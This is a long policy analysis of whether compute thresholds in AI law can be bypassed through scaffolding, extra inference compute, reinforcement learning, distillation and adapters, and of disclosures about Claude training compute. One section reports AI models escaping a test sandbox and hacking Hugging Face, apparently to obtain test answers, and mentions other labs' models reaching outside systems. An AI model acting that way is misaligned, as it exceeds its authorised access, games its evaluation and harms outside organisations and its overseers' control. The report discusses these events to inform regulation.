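Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed, a control most earlier comparisons lacked. On 45 difficult programming tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning an identical setup. Switching the model changed 26%. On a larger set of tasks, the data ruled out a difference above 5 points between harnesses in eight of twelve comparisons. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) similarly found that the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an agent solved a task, compared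 with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task itself.

There were exceptions. OpenCode, one of the three harnesses, trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model and led another harness by 14 points with a different model. It probably trailed because it did not ask the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. Failures like this can make a model look much weaker than it is. In an earlier study that Liu and Han describe, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one.

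These experiments compare one complete harness with another, so they don't show that scaffolding adds little. A model with no harness could not even open the files it had to repair. One of the three harnesses, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single command-line tool and no help with memory, and it does about as well as the elaborate commercial products. Most of the benefit seems to come from the first simple tools. This complicates regulation, because almost any customer can write software this simple.

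The choice of harness has a larger effect on cost than on success rates. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness could cost three to four times as much as the cheapest for the same model and tasks. Vats and Golev (2026) found in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times, while success rates differed by at most 8 points.

### Can a scaffold's gain be trained into the model?

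A developer might try to make a scaffold's benefit permanent by training the model on records of its own scaffolded work. Some of the gain would then move into the weights, and the training would at least count toward the legal total. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) examines when this can work.

Their theorem concerns the problem of deciding whether you can get from one town to another on a map of one-way roads. The scaffold sends the model only very easy questions, such as whether a road leads directly from town A to town B. It keeps a list of the towns it has reached, uses the model to check for roads out of each one, and adds any new towns to the list until it finds the destination or has no towns left to check. For N towns this takes at most N² questions, and the model can answer each one by looking up an entry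 in a table.

Without the scaffold, a model must work out the whole answer from the map in a fixed number of layers, so the number of steps it can do one after another is limited however large the map gets. Such computations fall in a complexity class called TC⁰, which covers circuits of fixed depth and moderate size. Route-finding is among the hardest problems in another class, NL, which covers problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. A widely believed conjecture holds that TC⁰ does not contain all of NL. If it is true, no model without the scaffold can answer correctly for every map.

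A little written reasoning doesn't take the model beyond TC⁰. If the length of the reasoning grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, there are few enough possible reasoning texts for a fixed-depth circuit to check them all in parallel.

The theorem depends on the conjecture. It concerns success on every possible map, so a model could still get most practical cases right. It also does not rule out success through much longer reasoning, which can extend what a model can compute. Many current models reason at great length, so the proof applies more directly to quick answers than to these models at full effort.

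The experiments tested whether the obstacle shows up in practice. In the first set, tiny models learned to write correctly nested brackets or to solve the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A scaffold that could search or backtrack improved their results considerably. Models of the same size trained on records of that search still performed well below the scaffolded ones. More records and longer training made little difference, but larger models eventually caught up. In a separate arithmetic test, a model that had learned to write out a long enough chain of steps also matched the scaffold.

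The more realistic test used Qwen3-1.7B, a small public model, on competition mathematics. The scaffold arranged 85 calls to the model in a tree. The first 64 each attempted the problem, the next 16 each combined four of the attempts, four more combined those results, and the last wrote the final answer. This system got 43.6% right, compared with about 31% for the model on its own. A student model of the same size, trained to imitate the system, levelled off near 36%, so training recovered roughly two-fifths of the gain. A 4-billion-parameter student closed the gap, though a larger model is probably better at mathematics to begin with.

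Gai and colleagues therefore found that a model of the same size can absorb part of what a scaffold adds, and nearly all of it when the scaffold is simple. The rest stays in the software that runs around the model. A count of training operations will miss that part however carefully a law lists the stages of training. (The next section covers distillation from stronger models.)

### Where the gains run out

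Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how far running time alone can take a model. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual, with the same simple scaffold throughout. The models could submit an answer, then revise it or try something else. The average gains were:

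| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

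The small gains on the two software tests partly reflect how generous the usual budgets already were. That does not explain HealthBench, where scores barely moved over a 600-fold increase in budget. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. In separate security tests, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. A test with a small budget can therefore understate what a model could do for someone prepared to spend more, which is a serious problem for any law that relies on test scores.

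On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model got feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it didn't. Even the lower figure overstates the gain for a user without an answer key, who would have to choose one answer, because the researchers gave credit if any submitted answer was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most tests. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

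Gains also shrink as a single session grows longer. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four agents for up to 100 million tokens on tasks with no perfect answer, such as making code for graphics chips run faster. They used Elo, the rating system from chess, to compare the agents' progress with repeated sampling, which starts afresh each time and keeps the best result. If one side has ten attempts and the other has one, the first side has a 10/11 chance of producing the best result. Those odds of ten to one correspond to 400 Elo points, so repeated sampling gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens.

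At first some of the agents improved faster than this, because they could learn from their earlier attempts. At the largest budgets, all four were improving more slowly, and starting over would have made better use of the next million tokens. In programming contests, the strongest human competitors kept improving for days and overtook the agents.

Better organisation can delay the slowdown. On one packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues got better results by dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions than by using one long session or ten short ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, used a 27-billion-parameter model and a budget of 100 agents. Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks, which included formal proofs and writing software exploits. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks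 where the researchers tested that arrangement. This setup is close to Case D, but it again needed a program that could score every attempt.

The point where extra tokens stop helping has generally risen over time. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the British study levelled off earlier than the newer ones, and Ruiloba Portilla found that the most useful token budget mostly grew from one half-year to the next. Many tasks still have a limit, though. In *FutureSim* (2026), a test of forecasting world events, GPT 5.5 was more accurate at higher reasoning settings, but the highest setting was no better than the one below it.

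The last limit is money, because a developer pays for training once but someone must pay for running time on every request. Pistillo and Villalobos think this could make extra running time an unattractive way around the rules. A company with millions of users could not afford to spend 1,000 times more on each answer. But at equal cost, Wang and colleagues' teams of small agents beat a frontier model on half of the tasks. Ord also points out that someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon needs good answers to only a few questions, and could afford to spend heavily on each.

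## How much can further training and copying add to a model?

Further training has to be done only once to improve every later copy of the model, while extra running time is needed for each use. Further training adds to the legal count of training compute, but a small addition can produce a large gain. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%, using about 4% as much chip time as the original training.

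### Fine-tuning and the 14% estimate

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in the same way as pre-training, but on data the developer selects for a purpose such as following instructions or solving equations. It is usually cheap, and Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that some fine-tuning costs less than 0.01% as much as pre-training.

They wanted a cutoff that would separate this ordinary use from retraining a model in disguise. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 formula for how prediction error falls as training compute grows. In the Chinchilla data, error varied by about 1% through chance, so they looked for a fall of about 2%, enough to be 95% sure that a model had really improved. In their version of the law, error shrinks with compute to the power of 0.15, so a 2% fall takes

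0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute. That is an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded to 15%.

The estimate applies to more training of the same kind. The Chinchilla experiments trained models from scratch on general text, so they reveal little about what a developer can achieve with well-chosen examples. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure compute savings. They also mention larger effects from less compute. Minerva, a language model fine-tuned on mathematics, made significant gains on difficult problems with less than 10% extra compute, and a method called UL2R drastically improved results on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% extra.

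### Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a large gain from little compute. DeepSeek trained a base model, V3, on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, programming and logic. The model attempted each question 16 times, and a program rewarded attempts that reached the right answer in the right format. The training software then compared each attempt's reward with the average for the group and adjusted the model's weights to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

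DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without showing it how to reason. Over 10,400 training rounds of 32 questions each, the model's answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%.

According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, training DeepSeek's V3 used 2,048 chips for 55 days, or about 2.7 million chip-hours. The further training that produced R1-Zero used 512 chips for 198 hours, 3.8% as much chip time. DeepSeek then trained the finished product, R1, to write more readably and handle a wider range of requests. Including that work and the preparation of its data, the total extra chip time was about 5.5% of V3's.

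Epoch AI estimated that the further training that produced R1-Zero used a fifth as much compute as pre-training, which looks too high. If every attempt had run to the maximum length that DeepSeek allowed, the model would have generated about 210 billion tokens. At ten operations per active parameter per token, that comes to 8×10^22 FLOP, or 2.4% of the 3.3×10^24 that the standard formula gives for pre-training V3. Very long texts take some extra computation that these formulas leave out, but probably not enough to account for the difference.

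An addition of about 5% would fall under the 15% cutoff, and also under Europe's one-third rule if a second company had made it. R1's total is still about a third of Europe's main threshold. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI also used less than 10% more compute to build o1 from GPT-4o, and the score on GPQA Diamond, the science test mentioned earlier, rose from 48% to 77%. Part of that gain came from letting o1 reason for longer at run time.

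Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training creates new ability or makes existing ability more reliable. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* examined the question with small models trained on chess and found some of both. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly made the models more likely to play correct moves they already favoured. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves that the models had almost never played, but also reinforced some wrong ones. The models became much better at solving a puzzle on the first attempt. For the larger models, however, the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts barely changed, so a user with 16 tries and a way to check the answers would have gained little from the extra training.

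The chess models with more pre-training also scored higher after reinforcement learning and improved faster during it. A regulator can therefore still get some idea from pre-training compute of how far later training can take a model. The best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) instead found that this share rose and then fell as the budget grew, and that pre-training took the largest share of compute in the best split.

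### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, discards the poor answers and trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token. In the original form of the technique, the student also learns the probabilities that the teacher assigned to other possible tokens. Companies that sell online access to a model don't usually reveal these probabilities, so outsiders train on the text alone.

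DeepSeek used R1 as a teacher for existing Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, training them on about 800,000 samples, three-quarters of them reasoning samples. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on the AIME. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning reached only 47.0%. If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens, training the student on them once would have taken about 8×10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/4,000 of the compute used to pre-train V3.

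Some published ratios overstate how much compute distillation saves. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of R1 scored 86% on the AIME, and that Qwen3-235B scored 85.7% with nearly 60,000 times as much training compute. But Qwen3-235B has only about 30 times as many parameters, so the student's entire training would have had to use about 1/2,000 as much text. The ratio almost certainly leaves out the student's own pre-training. It may be a fair comparison for someone who has already downloaded a small model, but a law that counts cumulative compute would include the pre-training.

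Small student models can also learn only so much from their teachers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on answers from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its score on simple word problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, although the starting score was so low that the model was probably also failing to answer in the expected form. On harder competition problems it reached only 12% to 16%, compared with 11% after training on questions and answers without the teachers' reasoning.

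A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily help. In *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026), the benefit to the student eventually shrank as the teacher became stronger. Gai and colleagues tried adjusting more of the weights in the small students of their scaffolded model, but this helped only a little.

The largest known attempts to copy leading models became public in 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a June letter in which Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba.

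*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, estimates that the MiniMax and Moonshot exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. That much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but it would add little to the compute counted under the law. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens takes 2.4×10^23 FLOP, or 2.4% of Europe's threshold.

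Sources disagree about how much these campaigns achieved. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. SCSP, an American think tank that wants distillation curbed, acknowledges in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that test scores alone can't show how much of a model's ability was copied and how much came from Chinese firms' own engineering.

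People who train models tend to be more sceptical. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that a teacher's answers mostly give the student a starting point, and that the big gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which the student practises on its own attempts. A teacher's answers cannot replace that practice. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, agrees and expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows.

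R1-Zero supports the sceptics because it learned to reason without a teacher's examples. But in DeepSeek's experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, copying a stronger model worked much better than practice. Distillation may therefore matter more for small models, which are the least likely to exceed compute thresholds, than for the strongest ones.

### Reusing and enlarging old models

A developer can also use an old model to help train a new one. In "kickstarting", a new model practises a task while learning from an already trained teacher, and may eventually outperform it. "Reincarnation" similarly reuses earlier agents in reinforcement learning. In model expansion, the developer copies a small model's weights into part of a larger network, fills the rest with new weights and continues training. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained.

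Pistillo and Villalobos based their estimates on earlier experiments, including these:

| Technique | What researchers trained | Reported saving in training |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Orca, taught by ChatGPT and GPT-4 | About 10 times less compute than ChatGPT |
| Distillation | MiniMA, taught by LLaMA2-7B | 50 times less compute |
| Kickstarting | Reinforcement-learning agents | 9.6 times fewer steps |
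| Reincarnation | Reinforcement-learning agents | 10 to 15 times to match the old agent, 2 to 5 times to surpass it |
| Expansion | GPT2-Medium | 22.5% |
| Expansion | BERT-Base | 39% to 45%, depending on the method |
| Expansion | DeiT-B, an image model | 76% |

They summarised distillation, kickstarting and reincarnation as cutting training compute by up to about tenfold. Part of their reasoning was that a student can be ten times smaller than its teacher, but a model's size is a poor guide to its training compute. DistilBERT had only 40% fewer parameters than its teacher, BERT, yet Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3% of BERT's compute. The tenfold figure also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Taken at face value, it would make the student in Case C, trained with 5×10^24 FLOP, about as capable as a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP. That is well past Europe's threshold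 and half of California's.

Across several papers, expansion reduced the compute needed to train a model by 20% to 76%. The 76% result comes from an image model, and the best result for a language model was about 60%. With a 76% reduction, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model using 2.4×10^25 FLOP. With a 20% reduction, it would need 8×10^25 FLOP. The language models in these experiments were tiny by current standards, so the reduction for frontier models could be quite different.

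### Narrow gains and catastrophic risk

Many of these gains are confined to particular tasks. R1-Zero improved in mathematics, programming and graduate-level science but remained weak at writing and at answering open-ended questions. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 10,000 documents scored by five leading models to predict how much attention readers would pay to a text. The small model statistically tied with the best single leading model on that task, but the experiment gives no evidence that it would do so on others.

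Lawmakers concerned with catastrophic risk still have reason to consider specialized models, because an attacker needs only the abilities the attack requires. A model that writes poor essays can be dangerous if it excels at breaking into computer networks.

Copying can also transfer an ability without its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. It also reports that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. Anthropic argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's protections. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the practice, but the argument is sound because some of those protections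 are filters outside the weights, which are not copied to the student model.

For narrow training, distillation needs a teacher model that will answer dangerous questions, and reinforcement learning needs a way to check the model's attempts. Software can quickly test whether an exploit works, but checking a laboratory procedure may take days and require a real laboratory. Cheap specialist models will therefore probably become a problem sooner in hacking than in biology.

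### Adapters as detachable parts

An adapter puts the result of fine-tuning in a separate file. Most of a model's weights are arranged in large grids of numbers, or matrices. The leading method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each original matrix W alone and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

W′ = W + γBA

γ is a fixed scaling factor, and the "rank" is the width of the thin matrices. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights, but B and A together contain only 8,000 at rank 1. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), adapters for a 9-billion-parameter model had between 4.5 million and 36 million parameters, or 0.05% to 0.39% of the total. At two bytes per parameter, the largest would take up about 72 megabytes, compared with 18 gigabytes for the model.

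Training an adapter takes about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, because every example still has to pass through the whole model. It saves more memory than compute, so an adapter needs little more hardware to train than the model needs to run.

Whether an adapter works as well as full fine-tuning depends on how much it has to learn. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, found no difference on small and medium-sized datasets, but adapters fell behind on very large ones. In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. The company explains this by noting that each attempt supplies only about one bit of information, which is whether the answer was right or wrong. Its run of 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each therefore supplied about 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 adapter had 3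 million parameters to store them in. By the same reasoning, the company predicts that an adapter could reproduce R1-Zero. However, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews several studies in which adapters trailed full fine-tuning by one or two percentage points.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) took this much further. Training 13 numbers, which fill 26 bytes, brought an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to 91% on simple mathematical word problems. A file that small can't contain much mathematics, so the training must have brought out ability that the model already had. Thinking Machines avoided Qwen models in its main tests because their pre-training had included data that improved their mathematics.

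Adapters can be very cheap. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports that one project, *Tina* (2025), substantially improved a model's reasoning for about $9. *Tina* applied reinforcement learning to one of DeepSeek's distilled students, which had already copied ability from R1, so the $9 paid only for the further improvement. A user can switch the added reasoning on or off without keeping a second copy of the model.

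These properties make an adapter the closest AI counterpart to a part that an owner bolts onto a legal gun. It is cheap, it leaves the original unchanged, and its maker can distribute it without the model, so the user downloads both and combines them. The company that trained the model may never learn of the adapter, the adapter's maker has used almost no compute, and the user has trained nothing.

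The comparison with a gun part is imperfect, because an adapter fits only the model it was made for. The user also needs that model's weights or an online service that will load the adapter, so the problem arises mainly with open models. An adapter may mostly release ability the model already had, whereas a gun part adds a mechanism the gun lacked. A safety test of the model alone could miss that ability.

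## Have powerful models already fallen below the legal line?

The experiments on scaffolds, reinforcement learning and distillation show that a model below a legal threshold can gain a lot of ability, but not whether any leading model is below one. Developers keep their total training compute secret, so for most models the public has only outsiders' estimates. Sam McCandlish partly answered the question by stating that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models were under California's line of 10^26 FLOP.

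### What Anthropic disclosed

McCandlish made the statement on X on 4 December. IT之家 reported the next day that some of the models had pushed the frontier of AI ability, and that some had used far less than 10^26. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation Anthropic needs. Kaplan published Anthropic's record of falling prediction error on the same day. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on LessWrong, Kaplan's publication also gives the 10^26 figure and adds that "in many cases they used considerably less".

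McCandlish said in the same discussion that the figure includes post-training, so Anthropic apparently didn't arrive at a low total by leaving out reinforcement learning. A law that counted every stage of training would therefore still not cover these models.

McCandlish named no models and gave no totals. "Most" implies that some Claude models were above the line, and those may well be the strongest. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong about the scale of AI training, guesses that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable took more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Nesov would put Opus 4.5 to 4.8 below the line, and possibly Opus 5.0. These are only guesses, and Nesov had to revise an earlier one to make them. The old estimate for the Opus 4 models was 3×10^26 FLOP, from about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The new one assumes half as many chips, each doing half as many operations per second:

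3×10^26 ÷ 4 = 7.5×10^25

The second halving comes from the number format. A chip of that generation performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and Nesov now thinks Anthropic used 16-bit. California's statute counts "integer or floating-point operations" without adjusting for their precision. An outsider who knows exactly how many chips a company ran, and for how long, could therefore still misestimate a model's compute by a factor of two and misjudge which side of the legal line it is on.

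### Is the frontier at 10^26 or 10^27?

Four days before the disclosure, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised proposals for a threshold at 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks said this was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models.

The two statements can both be true. Sacks was talking about leading models in general, and McCandlish about most of Anthropic's models. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so OpenAI, Google or xAI may have used 10^27 where Anthropic used a tenth of that. Anthropic's largest models could also be nearer Sacks's figure, though by Nesov's reasoning Claude Fable 5.0 used around 3×10^26, and only a larger model, which Anthropic has postponed until January 2027, would use 10^27 or more.

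But if McCandlish's account is accurate, Sacks's figure can't be right for every frontier model. A Claude model trained with 9×10^25 FLOP would be at only nine times the proposed cutoff. I give McCandlish's statement more weight because McCandlish has access to the numbers and works at a company with no obvious reason to understate them. However, the statement covers only one company, and nobody has published the totals that would show how many of the other leading models are under 10^26.

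### The break-in that California's law missed

In July 2026 OpenAI ran two models through a cybersecurity test with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and data sets. They were apparently looking for the test answers. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing in August, quotes Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems, and Meta reported a similar escape.

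California's SB 53 requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. A frontier company losing control of its models for four days is highly relevant evidence, yet OpenAI had no duty under the law to report it and disclosed it voluntarily.

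The published explanations for this disagree:

- **The compute line.** McCandlish, in IT之家's account, said that relying only on 10^26 had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.
- **The definition of an incident.** California officials said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. "Threshold" here seems to mean the severity of the harm. The Assembly's paper summarises the reportable harms as death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.
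- **The status of models in testing.** OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, drawing on reporting by Politico, presents the July escape as the reason for the request.

McCandlish's explanation has the least public evidence behind it. The models were OpenAI's, and McCandlish also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data. OpenAI has not published either model's total training compute. Both may have used less than 10^26 operations, in which case SB 53 would not have treated them as frontier models, but McCandlish's remark doesn't establish that they did.

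The explanation from testing is also incomplete. According to the Assembly's paper, one of the two models had already been released publicly. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* also addresses unreleased models, by providing for the confidential risk summaries on internal use. However, developers have no specific duty to watch for incidents while a model is being trained or tested, and OpenAI wants to add one.

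The remaining criterion, the definition of an incident, looks decisive. Even if both models had taken 10^27 FLOP to train and had been on sale for months, the break-in would not have met the harm test, because nobody has reported a death, an injury or anything near $1 billion in damage. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP would not have changed that by itself.

| Part of the law | Who points to it | Would changing it alone have forced a report? |
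|---|---|---|
| Compute line | McCandlish | Probably not, because the harm was too small |
| Definition of an incident | California officials | Yes, if the models were above 10^26 |
| Status of models in testing | OpenAI | Probably not, unless the new duty also covered lesser harms |

The table includes "probably" because of one clause in SB 53. Nobody has to get hurt for an incident to fall under this clause. It covers a frontier model using deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless the behaviour occurs in an evaluation designed to bring it out. A lawyer could argue that the July escape fits, because the models got around OpenAI's controls and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deceit. But exploiting a software flaw isn't clearly deception, and the officials evidently did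 not think the clause applied. If it did, the other two explanations would matter after all, because the clause covers only models above 10^26 and the testing environment would be part of the legal argument.

### How the gap got into the law

The legislature had considered a broader version of SB 53. A 2025 analysis by a California State Assembly committee lists several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The changes removed coverage of foundation models below the compute threshold, the Attorney General's power to make certain adjustments by regulation, and a requirement for independent audits from 2030. They also raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. If the first two provisions had survived, California would have had some authority over a model at 7.5×10^25 FLOP, and perhaps a way to update the law without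 a new vote.

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, and Pho reports that he thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. Wiener has a good case on incident reporting. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if the harm had not happened. It would have been no better than SB 53 on compute, because its threshold was no lower.

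The state had no reporting violation to pursue, so Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under older law on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach. The complaint alleges that the company failed to secure its testing, misled consumers about safety and withheld information from regulators. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the two main claims rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine courts have typically applied to products such as firearms and opioids. OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Tess Vartanian, a legal fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called both claims "novel, untested legal arguments" and said lawsuits come too late anyway.

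These claims have an advantage over SB 53 because neither depends on how many operations went into a model. A court can ask what OpenAI did and what damage followed. But a company can't know in advance exactly what the law requires of it.

### Two proposals for repair

OpenAI published its request on 21 August, a month after disclosing the break-in. The request would require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements at every stage of development.

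Because that definition includes the word "could", a model's conduct would be enough under OpenAI's version, whereas the present law mostly requires injury or enormous damage. The July break-in would surely have qualified. But the request covers only frontier models, a category that SB 53 ties to 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and OpenAI is not reported to have asked to change that threshold. A model trained with 9×10^25 FLOP could do the same thing and remain outside the amended law.

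OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, and some observers doubt its motives. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who suggested that the new rules might also protect the company's lead. OpenAI said its own improved safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a smaller competitor might struggle to absorb the same costs. The worry is reasonable, but a company that has just lost control of two models also has more ordinary reasons to want its rivals held to the same standard.

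California's Government Operations Agency went further in a report released on 18 November, with advice from four outside experts, among them the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the main recommendations:

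- The state would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check companies against them during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incident.
- Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down a model, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

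The first two address the July incident. Testing that begins during training would cover an unreleased model, and wider reporting could make incidents reportable even without a death or a billion-dollar loss. The effect on the compute line is less clear. The summary describes standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, that would include every developer below 10^26, including thousands that have never come near the frontier, so a statute would presumably still need some cutoff. The legislature has not yet turned these recommendations into law.

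### Evasion or drift?

All the public evidence suggests that the Claude models drifted below the legal line. Anthropic has a financial reason to make training cheaper, whatever California's law says. McCandlish disclosed the figures voluntarily and acknowledged that doing so had a competitive downside. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a line at 10^25 for large developers, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. A company that had squeezed its models under 10^26 to escape regulation would be unlikely to announce it and ask for a lower line.

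A lobbying strategy would not explain why the models were small, even if a cynic were right that Anthropic wants the lower line to burden competitors. That charge is close to Sacks's complaint.

Anthropic would also gain very little from evasion. McCandlish's "most" suggests that at least one Claude model is above 10^26, which already makes the company a frontier developer. Keeping another model below the line would then mainly spare it a safety report for that model. SB 53's penalties are trivial for a company of this size, so it would not be sensible to cripple a flagship model to avoid the report or the penalties.

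OpenAI's data show how quickly a fixed legal line can go out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the prediction error of 13 OpenAI base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. On a logarithmic scale, the error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The data don't separate better methods from larger training runs, so they can't prove that OpenAI's models are also falling below the threshold. But the models were measured before any reinforcement learning or scaffolding, so the acceleration began in the main training.

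Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 FLOP and that methods that became available later in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of three. If so, Anthropic could now build an equally capable model with 10^26 FLOP, which is exactly California's line. Another improvement of the same size would lower the requirement to about 3.3×10^25 FLOP. McCandlish expects such improvements to come faster as AI does more of the research into algorithms.

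backslashN considers this bad news for more than state law, because several proposals for international agreements depend on monitoring large computing clusters. One of these, Plan A, would let researchers publish their algorithmic advances, reasoning that nobody could exploit them without a cluster that inspectors were already watching. If 10^26 FLOP or less is enough for a frontier model, smaller and less visible clusters become dangerous sooner. Nesov replied that the danger depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need, which could still be well above 10^26 FLOP.

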